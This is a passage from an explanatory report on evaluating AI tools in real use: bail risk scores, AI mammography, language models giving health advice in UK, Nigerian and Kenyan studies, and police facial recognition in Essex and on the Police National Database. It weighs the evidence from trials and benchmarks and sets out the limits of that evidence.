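The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the full 30 months of cases. The scores again changed decisions modestly. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But the share of people who committed a new crime did not differ significantly between the group with scores (28%)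 and the group without (27%). Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the scores may have predicted poorly. Bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented very little crime by improving bail decisions, and a better accuracy test beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

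In a 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt announced that judges in the county would get the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the summary of the final report appeared.

### What a trial cannot settle

Software can change before a trial reports its results. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its final results came out almost five years after the first woman enrolled. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them. These tests can show whether the scores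 have improved, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

A trial also tests only one way of using a tool, and success with one arrangement is only weak evidence for another. In the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found only 6 cancers among the 30,464 examinations that the software scored 7 or lower. MASAI did not test letting the software clear these women without a radiologist, although a screening programme might be tempted to do so. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the ScreenTrustCAD study used a different arrangement, adding AI as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results.

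The places that take part in trials are rarely typical. The hospital that ran MASAI chose to do so, and its staff were probably more interested in AI and better prepared for it than staff elsewhere. The women in the trial were close to a full cross-section of those who attend screening, since Hernström and colleagues report that only 172 of 106,106 declined to join. Dane County's officials volunteered to have their courts tested, so they too were probably more interested and better prepared than their counterparts elsewhere. The county's result may not apply where the scores predict better or judges follow them more often. The researchers have since run a second trial of the assessment in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses the data to look for ways to improve it.

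Staff can also carry what they learn from one group into the other. A judge who sees the scores in half the cases may start to weigh criminal history in the same way in the rest, which would make the scores seem less influential than they are. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions With Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges, based on the Dane County data, to study how such biases affect the result. Habits may also change after a trial ends. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists who come to trust the software may rely on it too much, so a hospital could lose some of the benefit even if the software stays the same.

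## Experiments with people using language models for health questions

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in free text, and its answer depends on how the user describes the problem. Testing the model alone leaves out the user, who has to choose which symptoms to mention and decide what to do with the reply.

### How medical benchmarks work

The oldest medical benchmarks for language models use exam questions. MedQA, the most widely used, takes multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient in full. The model's score is the share of questions it gets right, and a human needs about 60% to pass. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that models now get nearly perfect scores on licensing exams. These questions therefore no longer distinguish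 well between the best models.

Other benchmarks, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, grade conversations. A model replies to a health conversation, and a grader checks the reply against a list of criteria. A reply about chest pain might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting a painkiller. The grader is usually another language model, because paying doctors to read thousands of replies is expensive.

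Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, built a benchmark from questions that doctors had actually asked. They used 620 questions from OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that answers clinical questions. For each question, doctors in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which system had written them. The score is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost:

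| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 points | +30 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 points | −14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 points | +4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 points | −19 points |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and it has had ample opportunity to tune its product to questions like these. Its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14 points, on questions from HealthBench. Length also mattered, since every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

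These scores rank the systems but do not show whether any of them is good enough, since all four could be excellent or poor. Feng and colleagues also had language models judge the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best but not about the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This is a problem for any benchmark graded by a language model.

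### What happened when the public used the models

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to imagine that the symptoms were their own and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers. Participants counted as correct about the condition if they named at least one on that list.

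The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, who could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, such as the NHS website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
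| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants in each of the three groups using the models did so in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than the participants using models, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 46%.

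The models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time, so even people who followed them perfectly would have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Participants were right about 43% of the time, with or without a model. The gap between the models alone and the participants using them was therefore about 13 points, compared with 60 for naming the condition, but the level of care matters more for a patient's safety.

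The scoring may also explain some of the larger gap. A longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one, and participants named only 1.33 on average, so the models had an advantage if they named more when tested alone.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

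Participants then had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants gave as final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Neither of two cheaper tests predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

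The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully and read the answer more carefully, or might panic and do neither.

### Would newer models do better?

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models were old by the time the results came out in February 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of it with newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

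The closest thing to a repeat is SymptomAI, a Google study whose abstract appears on Yun Liu's Google Research page. Joe Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents that asked about their symptoms and suggested diagnoses. For 517 users who had reported a clinician's diagnosis, a panel of clinicians evaluated the suggestions. The agents' suggestions were more accurate than those of clinicians who had read the same conversations. Agents that interviewed the user before suggesting anything did much better than those that let the user lead the conversation.

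This suggests that a model can recover much of what patients leave out if it asks them questions. However, the study compared the accuracy of the agents' diagnoses, and the abstract does not report whether users understood the diagnoses or chose the right care.

Other researchers have tested newer chatbots on written cases without human users. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of emergencies, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Its advice in borderline cases often became less urgent when the description mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms.

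That finding rests on very few cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the "more than half" is 33 of 64 answers to variations on four cases, all either asthma attacks or a dangerous complication of diabetes. The paper re-ran the cases on six newer models, changing the wording of the question and the form of the answer but not the medical facts, and argues that the format affects the failure rate.

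Chatbots can also overestimate urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but mostly overestimated the urgency of the other cases. GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42% of all cases, and GPT-5, the newer model, did so in 46%.

### Dividing the gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from Bean and colleagues' experiment to estimate how much of the fall from 95% to 34% came from each difference between the benchmark and real use. They changed one condition at a time:

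| Who describes the symptoms | Form | Whose answer counts | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One message | The model's | 95% | |
| Participants | One message | The model's | 83% | 12 points |
| Participants | Conversation | The model's | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants | Conversation | The participant's | 34% | 30 points |

The general formula is:

Accuracy in use − accuracy on the benchmark = Σ Γₐ

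Each Γₐ is the change in accuracy when researchers drop one assumption, a, such as the assumption that doctors write the questions.

The size of each Γ depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had introduced conversation first, while the model still had the doctors' complete description. The model would have had little left to ask, so accuracy might have fallen only from 95% to 90%. Switching to the participants' wording would then have lowered it to 64%. Conversation would account for 5 points instead of 19, and wording for 26 instead of 12, even though the models and the people were the same.

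Raman and colleagues note that these two steps add up to 31 points in either order, but this is true only if both come before the participants' decision. In the published order, participants gave 34 correct answers for every 64 the models gave, or 53%. If they had kept the same share of the models' correct answers to the doctors' descriptions, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50% at that step, and the participants' decisions would account for 45 points rather than 30.

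The 64% is also slightly uncertain. Bean and colleagues' counts of how often the models mentioned a relevant condition average 69%, which would split the gap into 26 and 35 points. Raman and colleagues present the method as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first, and warn that the numbers may not apply to other studies. "About half" is also best read as a rough estimate that may not apply elsewhere.

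### Why a better benchmark can close only part of it

Raman and colleagues call the first two steps "task assumptions" because researchers can test them with conversations alone. Researchers can collect messages from real patients, compare them with the benchmark's questions, and add the messages to the benchmark if they differ. Such a difference is a distribution shift, which better test data can fix.

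The last step rests on an "outcome assumption". A transcript contains the model's advice but not what the patient did next. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* that someone who is told they may have appendicitis and decides to wait is no better off than someone who got the wrong diagnosis. Researchers therefore need to observe people's decisions, and simulated patients can't replace real ones if their behavior differs as much as GPT-4o's did.

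This limits what a benchmark can measure, but models can still improve. A model that gave one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities might remove much of the last 30 points, but its developers would need an experiment with people to find out.

Raman and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a benchmark should also fill in a "BenchmarkCard". The card records who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. A hospital or company then notes whether each answer also applies to its planned use. For a chatbot that advises the public, almost none of the answers on the card for Bean and colleagues' benchmark would apply.

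The hospital would then test the task assumptions with a sample of real conversations and run experiments with people only for the outcome assumptions that matter most. This seems a sensible way to save money, though nobody has yet shown that the cards change decisions.

### Health workers in Nigeria

People with some medical training might use a model better than the public does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 community health workers in the study had three-year diplomas. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker examined the patient, wrote a plan, received a language model's comments on it and revised the plan.

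A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could check many of the plans against test results instead of relying on opinion alone.

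The health workers liked the model. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the comments had helped them give better care. The laboratory results do not support this:

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with symptoms and a positive test | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Health worker orders a test, before comments | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
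| Health worker orders a test, after comments | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Physician orders a test | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

For malaria, the model's comments led health workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treatment, but the health worker removed the test. For anaemia, health workers added 27 tests and found one case. Testing 27 randomly chosen patients with symptoms would have found about three, although with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance. The share of patients who would have received the right treatment for the three conditions did not improve significantly.

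The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. They were an imperfect standard, since they ordered tests for hardly any of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

Part of the problem was the model's advice. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones, much like the public in the British experiment. Giving the model the physician's notes on the symptoms improved its advice about tests but otherwise made little difference.

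Three academic doctors also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, two doctors per patient. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, a clear improvement. A study that relied only on such reviews would have reported a success, but the physicians who had met these same patients saw no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to take the tablets.

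### The Penda clinics in Kenya

The most encouraging field results come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during each visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red warning that the clinician must read before continuing. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

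*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. With GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, the reductions looked larger, at 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study.

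A randomised trial at Penda followed in April 2025, led mostly by outside researchers. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that 103 clinical officers, who have three-year diplomas, worked with or without the tool for nearly three months. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

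After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, this imbalance makes the raw percentages misleading.

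The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may well help a little.

The notes were clearly better with the tool. Independent physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham based its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, on results like this one. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may have been partly grading GPT-4o's writing. Prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure did not improve measurably.

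The clinicians also fully followed only 20% of 1,000 red warnings, though the physicians judged about 92% of them to be safe and appropriate. More trust in the model would probably have helped here, but it might not have in Nigeria, where more than a third of the suggestions led away from the physician's plan.

### AMIE and its safety stops

Google has tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a model that talks to patients before they see a doctor. Peter Brodeur and colleagues asked adults with an urgent appointment at one primary care centre to describe their problem to AMIE up to five days beforehand. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary. According to Google Research, 114 patients enrolled between April and November 2025, and 98 completed both the conversation and the appointment.

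A physician watched every conversation and had instructions to step in if it met safety criteria the researchers had set in advance, but no conversation met them. The physicians noted one invented statement and added medical information in five conversations. Doctors filled out 44 surveys about transcripts they had read before the visit. In 33 of them, they called AMIE helpful for preparation, and in 25 they said it might have changed what they did.

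This is good evidence that AMIE can interview real patients under supervision. It is weaker evidence of safety, because even if 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved patients' care.

### Should benchmarks do more than produce a shortlist?

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that developers should use benchmarks only to find promising models, never to justify deploying them. It points out that many systems with high accuracy on old data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. It calls for more prospective studies and for policies that reward them.

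The opposing argument is that the benchmarks were unrealistic and that better ones could predict much more. Feng and colleagues partly support this by arguing that tests should use questions doctors actually ask and have specialists judge the answers. Raman and colleagues' figures also support it, since about half of the gap came from differences that a benchmark could include. But Feng and colleagues measured which answers doctors preferred, which may not show whether the answers help patients. The Nigerian health workers also preferred having the advice, though it did little for their patients.

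The existing experiments tested too few models to show whether a model with a higher exam score helps people more. Bean and colleagues showed that exam scores did not predict which scenarios people would get wrong, but they compared only three models. Their results hint that a higher score may not help more, since Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The Nigerian study and the Penda trial each tested only one tool, so neither can show whether a higher-scoring model would have done more good.

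A decisive study would take ten or more models with a wide range of scores and randomly assign people to use them on the same problems. Researchers would publish their predictions from each benchmark beforehand, then check them again with different users and with models released later. If a benchmark of real questions predicted people's decisions to within a few points, developers could reasonably rely on it for routine model updates, but if it predicted no better than exam questions, the position paper would be right.

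Such a study is practical if the outcome is a decision about a written scenario. Distinguishing two models whose users are right 45% and 50% of the time takes about 1,600 responses per model. Bean and colleagues collected 600 per group. Patients' health is much harder to use as the outcome. The Penda researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and a new model would probably be out before they had finished. Laboratory tests like those in Nigeria are a possible compromise, since they show whether patients would get the right treatment without researchers having to wait for rare cases of serious harm.

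## Field tests and pilots run by police and public authorities

Hospital staff can usually find out later whether a system was right about a patient. This is harder for public authorities, because a police force that scans a crowd doesn't know who most of the people are, and a welfare office learns the truth mainly about the applications it investigates. Some have still tested their systems under realistic conditions, for instance by hiring actors to walk past police cameras or by investigating welfare applications purely as a test.

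### Facial recognition on the street in Essex

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, which is a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software scores each comparison. If a passer-by's best score reaches the operating threshold, officers get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. Essex Police, just east of London, began using software from the Israeli company Corsight in August 2024, with a threshold of 55 on a scale from 1 to 100.

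The recognition rate, a kind of sensitivity, is the share of watchlisted people's passes that produce a correct alert. The false alert rate is the share of everyone else's passes that produce an alert. College of Policing guidance to forces suggests keeping the false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations.

Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, explains that the force tried the system on its own officers in July 2024, recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and then chose 55 to be more cautious. For evidence about bias, the force relied at first on figures from Corsight. Some of these supposedly came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the institute held no information to support them, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force also commissioned two independent tests,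 which gave very different results:

| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 401 actors, extras and police cadets | 188 actors |
| Setting | Video from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 | Live police cameras in Chelmsford, early 2025 |
| Observations | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| Recognition rate at a threshold of 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Difference between Black and White participants | 3 points, not significant | About 10 points, significant |

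For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national institute for measurement, replayed video that police had recorded to test another company's product. In the video, participants each walked past the cameras about ten times, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Researchers added photographs of the participants, taken the same day, to a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. To count false alerts, they ran the video again without the participants' photographs on the watchlist.

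At a threshold of 55, the second run produced 7 false alerts, a rate of 0.17%. Police watchlists are much shorter than 180,000, and the researchers assumed that a list one tenth as long would produce one tenth as many false alerts. This gives a rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. The estimates are rough because all 7 false alerts involved the same three people. Even so, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 1 in 2,400 for the list of 18,000, which still meets the College of Policing's guidance.

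The Cambridge researchers had their actors walk past cameras on marked vans while police were using the cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a recognition rate of 50.7% and describes false matches, of which there were 6 in the whole study, as extremely rare.

### Why one test found 89% and the other 51%

Nobody has published a full explanation, but the conditions differed in several ways. The 2022 recordings were all made on sunny days, while the actors in Chelmsford walked past in winter. The laboratory's participants were told not to look down at their phones as they approached. The cameras were also different, and the software version may have been too.

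The recognition rate varied with conditions even within the laboratory's test. It was 84% on Oxford Street in London on 7 July, 91% there a week later, and 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

Essex Police had some earlier evidence that its system was missing people. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force replayed that day's video with the threshold lowered to 40. The software flagged the same five people it had flagged on the day, one of them wrongly, and four more who appeared to be on the watchlist. If those four were on it, the system had found only four of eight watchlisted people on the day. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the Cambridge figure much better than the laboratory's.

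The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to what happens in Essex, since it comes from the force's own cameras. The laboratory's test is more useful for comparing products, because researchers can run any company's software on the same video. Members of the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to talk to both research teams together to find out why they disagreed. Essex Police publicly compared the studies in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) and noted that conditions affected recognition in both, but did not explain the gap.

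### Differences between groups

The laboratory reported these rates with the watchlist of 180,000:

| Group | Recognition rate at 55 | False alerts at 55 | False alerts at 50 | False alerts at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 94.3% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 3.14% |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 0.22% | 0.44% | 2.00% |
| Asian women | 89.2% | 0% | 0% | 4.34% |
| White women | 88.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.24% |
| Black women | 87.8% | 0.83% | 2.67% | 10.24% |
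| White men | 86.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% |

A difference in recognition rates affects people on the watchlist. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that offenders who pass the cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). False alerts affect people whom the police have no reason to stop.

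The two studies' recognition results differ less than they seem to. The laboratory's software recognised Black participants in 90.8% of passes and White participants in 87.6%, so the odds of recognition were about 1.4 times as high for Black participants. Rates of 55% and 45% are 10 percentage points apart, but the odds are still only about 1.5 times as high. The same difference in odds can therefore produce a large percentage-point gap when the software recognises half of the people and a small one when it recognises nine in ten.

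The studies may also have reached different conclusions about significance because of how they treated repeated walks. The Cambridge actors walked past an average of about 12 times each. If all 2,251 observations were independent, a 10-point gap between Black participants and everyone else would be about four times its standard error, and chance would almost never produce it. If every walk by the same person had the same result, the gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error. The actual ratio is somewhere between the two. The laboratory avoided this problem by first calculating a rate for each person.

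The laboratory may have missed a real difference. It compared all six groups at once and found nothing significant, but the gap between Black men and White men is 8 points, give or take 5, which chance would rarely produce even allowing for the number of possible pairs. Part of the gap probably comes from the locations rather than the software, because more Black participants attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when recognition was highest.

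There is much less evidence on false alerts. Black people made up about a quarter of the observations in the Cambridge study but four of the six people whom the software misidentified. If the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone, there would be about a 3% chance that four or more of the six would be Black. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that the researchers called this finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

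The laboratory considered the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not significant, but this is weak reassurance because only three people had false alerts. At a threshold of 50, the differences were significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, Black women would have a false alert rate of about 1 in 375, well above the College of Policing's limit, and the laboratory judged this setting not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate would be about 1 in 3,700, which the laboratory accepted.

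Essex Police's watchlists average about 2,000 people, so the shorter test list is closer to what the force uses. But the laboratory's list had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people, and the make-up of a watchlist affects which groups get false alerts. The force does not routinely record the ethnicity of the people on its lists.

The force compared the two studies and wrote that neither had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is too strong, given the Cambridge researchers' comment about the six errors and the laboratory's results at lower thresholds.

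### The pause and the return

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings describes each one. The first involved a very small image file that the system should have rejected. The second scored 55.19, just above the threshold, and the two people did look alike. The third involved a large, side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46.

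The third error is the most informative, and no threshold under discussion would have prevented it. In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, but the watchlist consisted of custody photographs, which normally show the face from the front. A force looking for a missing child has to use whatever photograph the family can provide.

The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published an audit of the force. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) attributes the pause to potential accuracy and bias risks. The force told reporters it had stopped because of potential bias in the Cambridge results. Jennings cites both the false alerts and the Cambridge results.

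During the pause, the force and Corsight raised the minimum size of faces in watchlist photographs and in live video. This should prevent errors like the first, but probably not errors like the third. Corsight also said it had changed the algorithm to reduce the difference in recognition between groups, so the force may now be using a version that neither research team tested.

The force kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the scientific adviser to the police, had told it that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the recognition rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile. The 0.23 figure appears to be for the watchlist of 180,000. With a watchlist of 2,000, the false alert rate would rise by about 0.0026 points, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 passers-by.

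Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each of the two errors is relative to the other, as in the cost formula described earlier. The force scanned about 34,000 faces and had fewer than five alerts per deployment. A threshold of 51 would therefore add roughly ten false alerts for each extra wanted person found, based on the laboratory's figures, or closer to one, based on the force's own record of false alerts.

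Those two ratios differ because the force has recorded far fewer false alerts than the laboratory's rate implies. Before the pause, it counted 4 among 2.6 million faces, whereas the laboratory's rate would predict about 50. That prediction may be wrong because it rests on three people. The force's count may also be too low, because officers cannot check whether an alert was wrong if they lose the person in the crowd.

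The force started using the system again in April 2026. By the summer, it had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, with 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a company announcement described in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the rate recorded before the pause, we would expect about half a false alert in that many faces, so finding none does not show that the system has improved. Officers also intervened after only 143 of the 173 alerts, so they may never have checked the other 30.

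The alert rate has changed more noticeably, from about one alert per 7,400 faces before the pause to one per 2,000 after it. The system may now recognise more of the people on the watchlist, but longer watchlists or different locations could have the same effect. Another test with actors would help settle the question.

The Cambridge researchers also studied whether the cameras reduce crime, which even a high recognition rate would not show. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the researchers found no noticeable effect during or after deployments.

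### The threshold for the Police National Database

British police also use facial recognition after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera. Software compares it with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns a list of possible matches, which trained staff check.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software, made by the company Cognitec, with photographs of the same 401 participants. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the suspect is not in the database. The researchers therefore also ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs they had left out, and counted how often the software returned a match at different thresholds:

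| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False match, all groups | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| False match, Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| False match, Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| False match, Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| False match, Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
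| False match, White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| False match, White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search with a picture of a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as one with a picture of a White woman. At 0.9, there were no false matches for anyone, and the software found the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. Raising the threshold therefore protects innocent people in every group, but the software then misses more suspects in some groups than in others.

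The people at risk from a false match are those already in the database, because the police may start to treat them as suspects. The risk to each group depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.7 if the searches matched the ethnicity and sex of people arrested:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches |
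|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women would have far more false matches than their share of arrests suggests, but Asian men would have three times as many in total. These figures assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one probably does not have.

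The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If false matches grew in proportion, the rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well lit. Security camera pictures may score lower even when the match is correct, so a threshold that loses few correct matches in the laboratory could lose many in practice.

### Fewer leads, and a lower threshold

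Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision a month later, according to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that a tactic that had once been effective now produced little useful information.

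The documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey give the number of leads but not how many were right, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much the police lost. The missing results could all have been false matches, in which case the higher threshold would have saved officers' time, or many could have been correct matches from poor pictures. The council could have found out by running a random sample of searches at both thresholds and following up the extra matches from the lower one.

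The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias. But it also described the loss of operational effectiveness as significant, and it gave way to the forces' complaints. If it had decided beforehand how many false matches it would tolerate and how many correct ones it was willing to lose, it could have judged the threshold against those limits instead of relying on complaints.

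The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the laboratory's later results in December 2025 on its page *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025). It said that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and that trained officers review every result. It also said that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, which it planned to test in early 2026. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, so outsiders cannot tell which column of the laboratory's results is closest to current practice.

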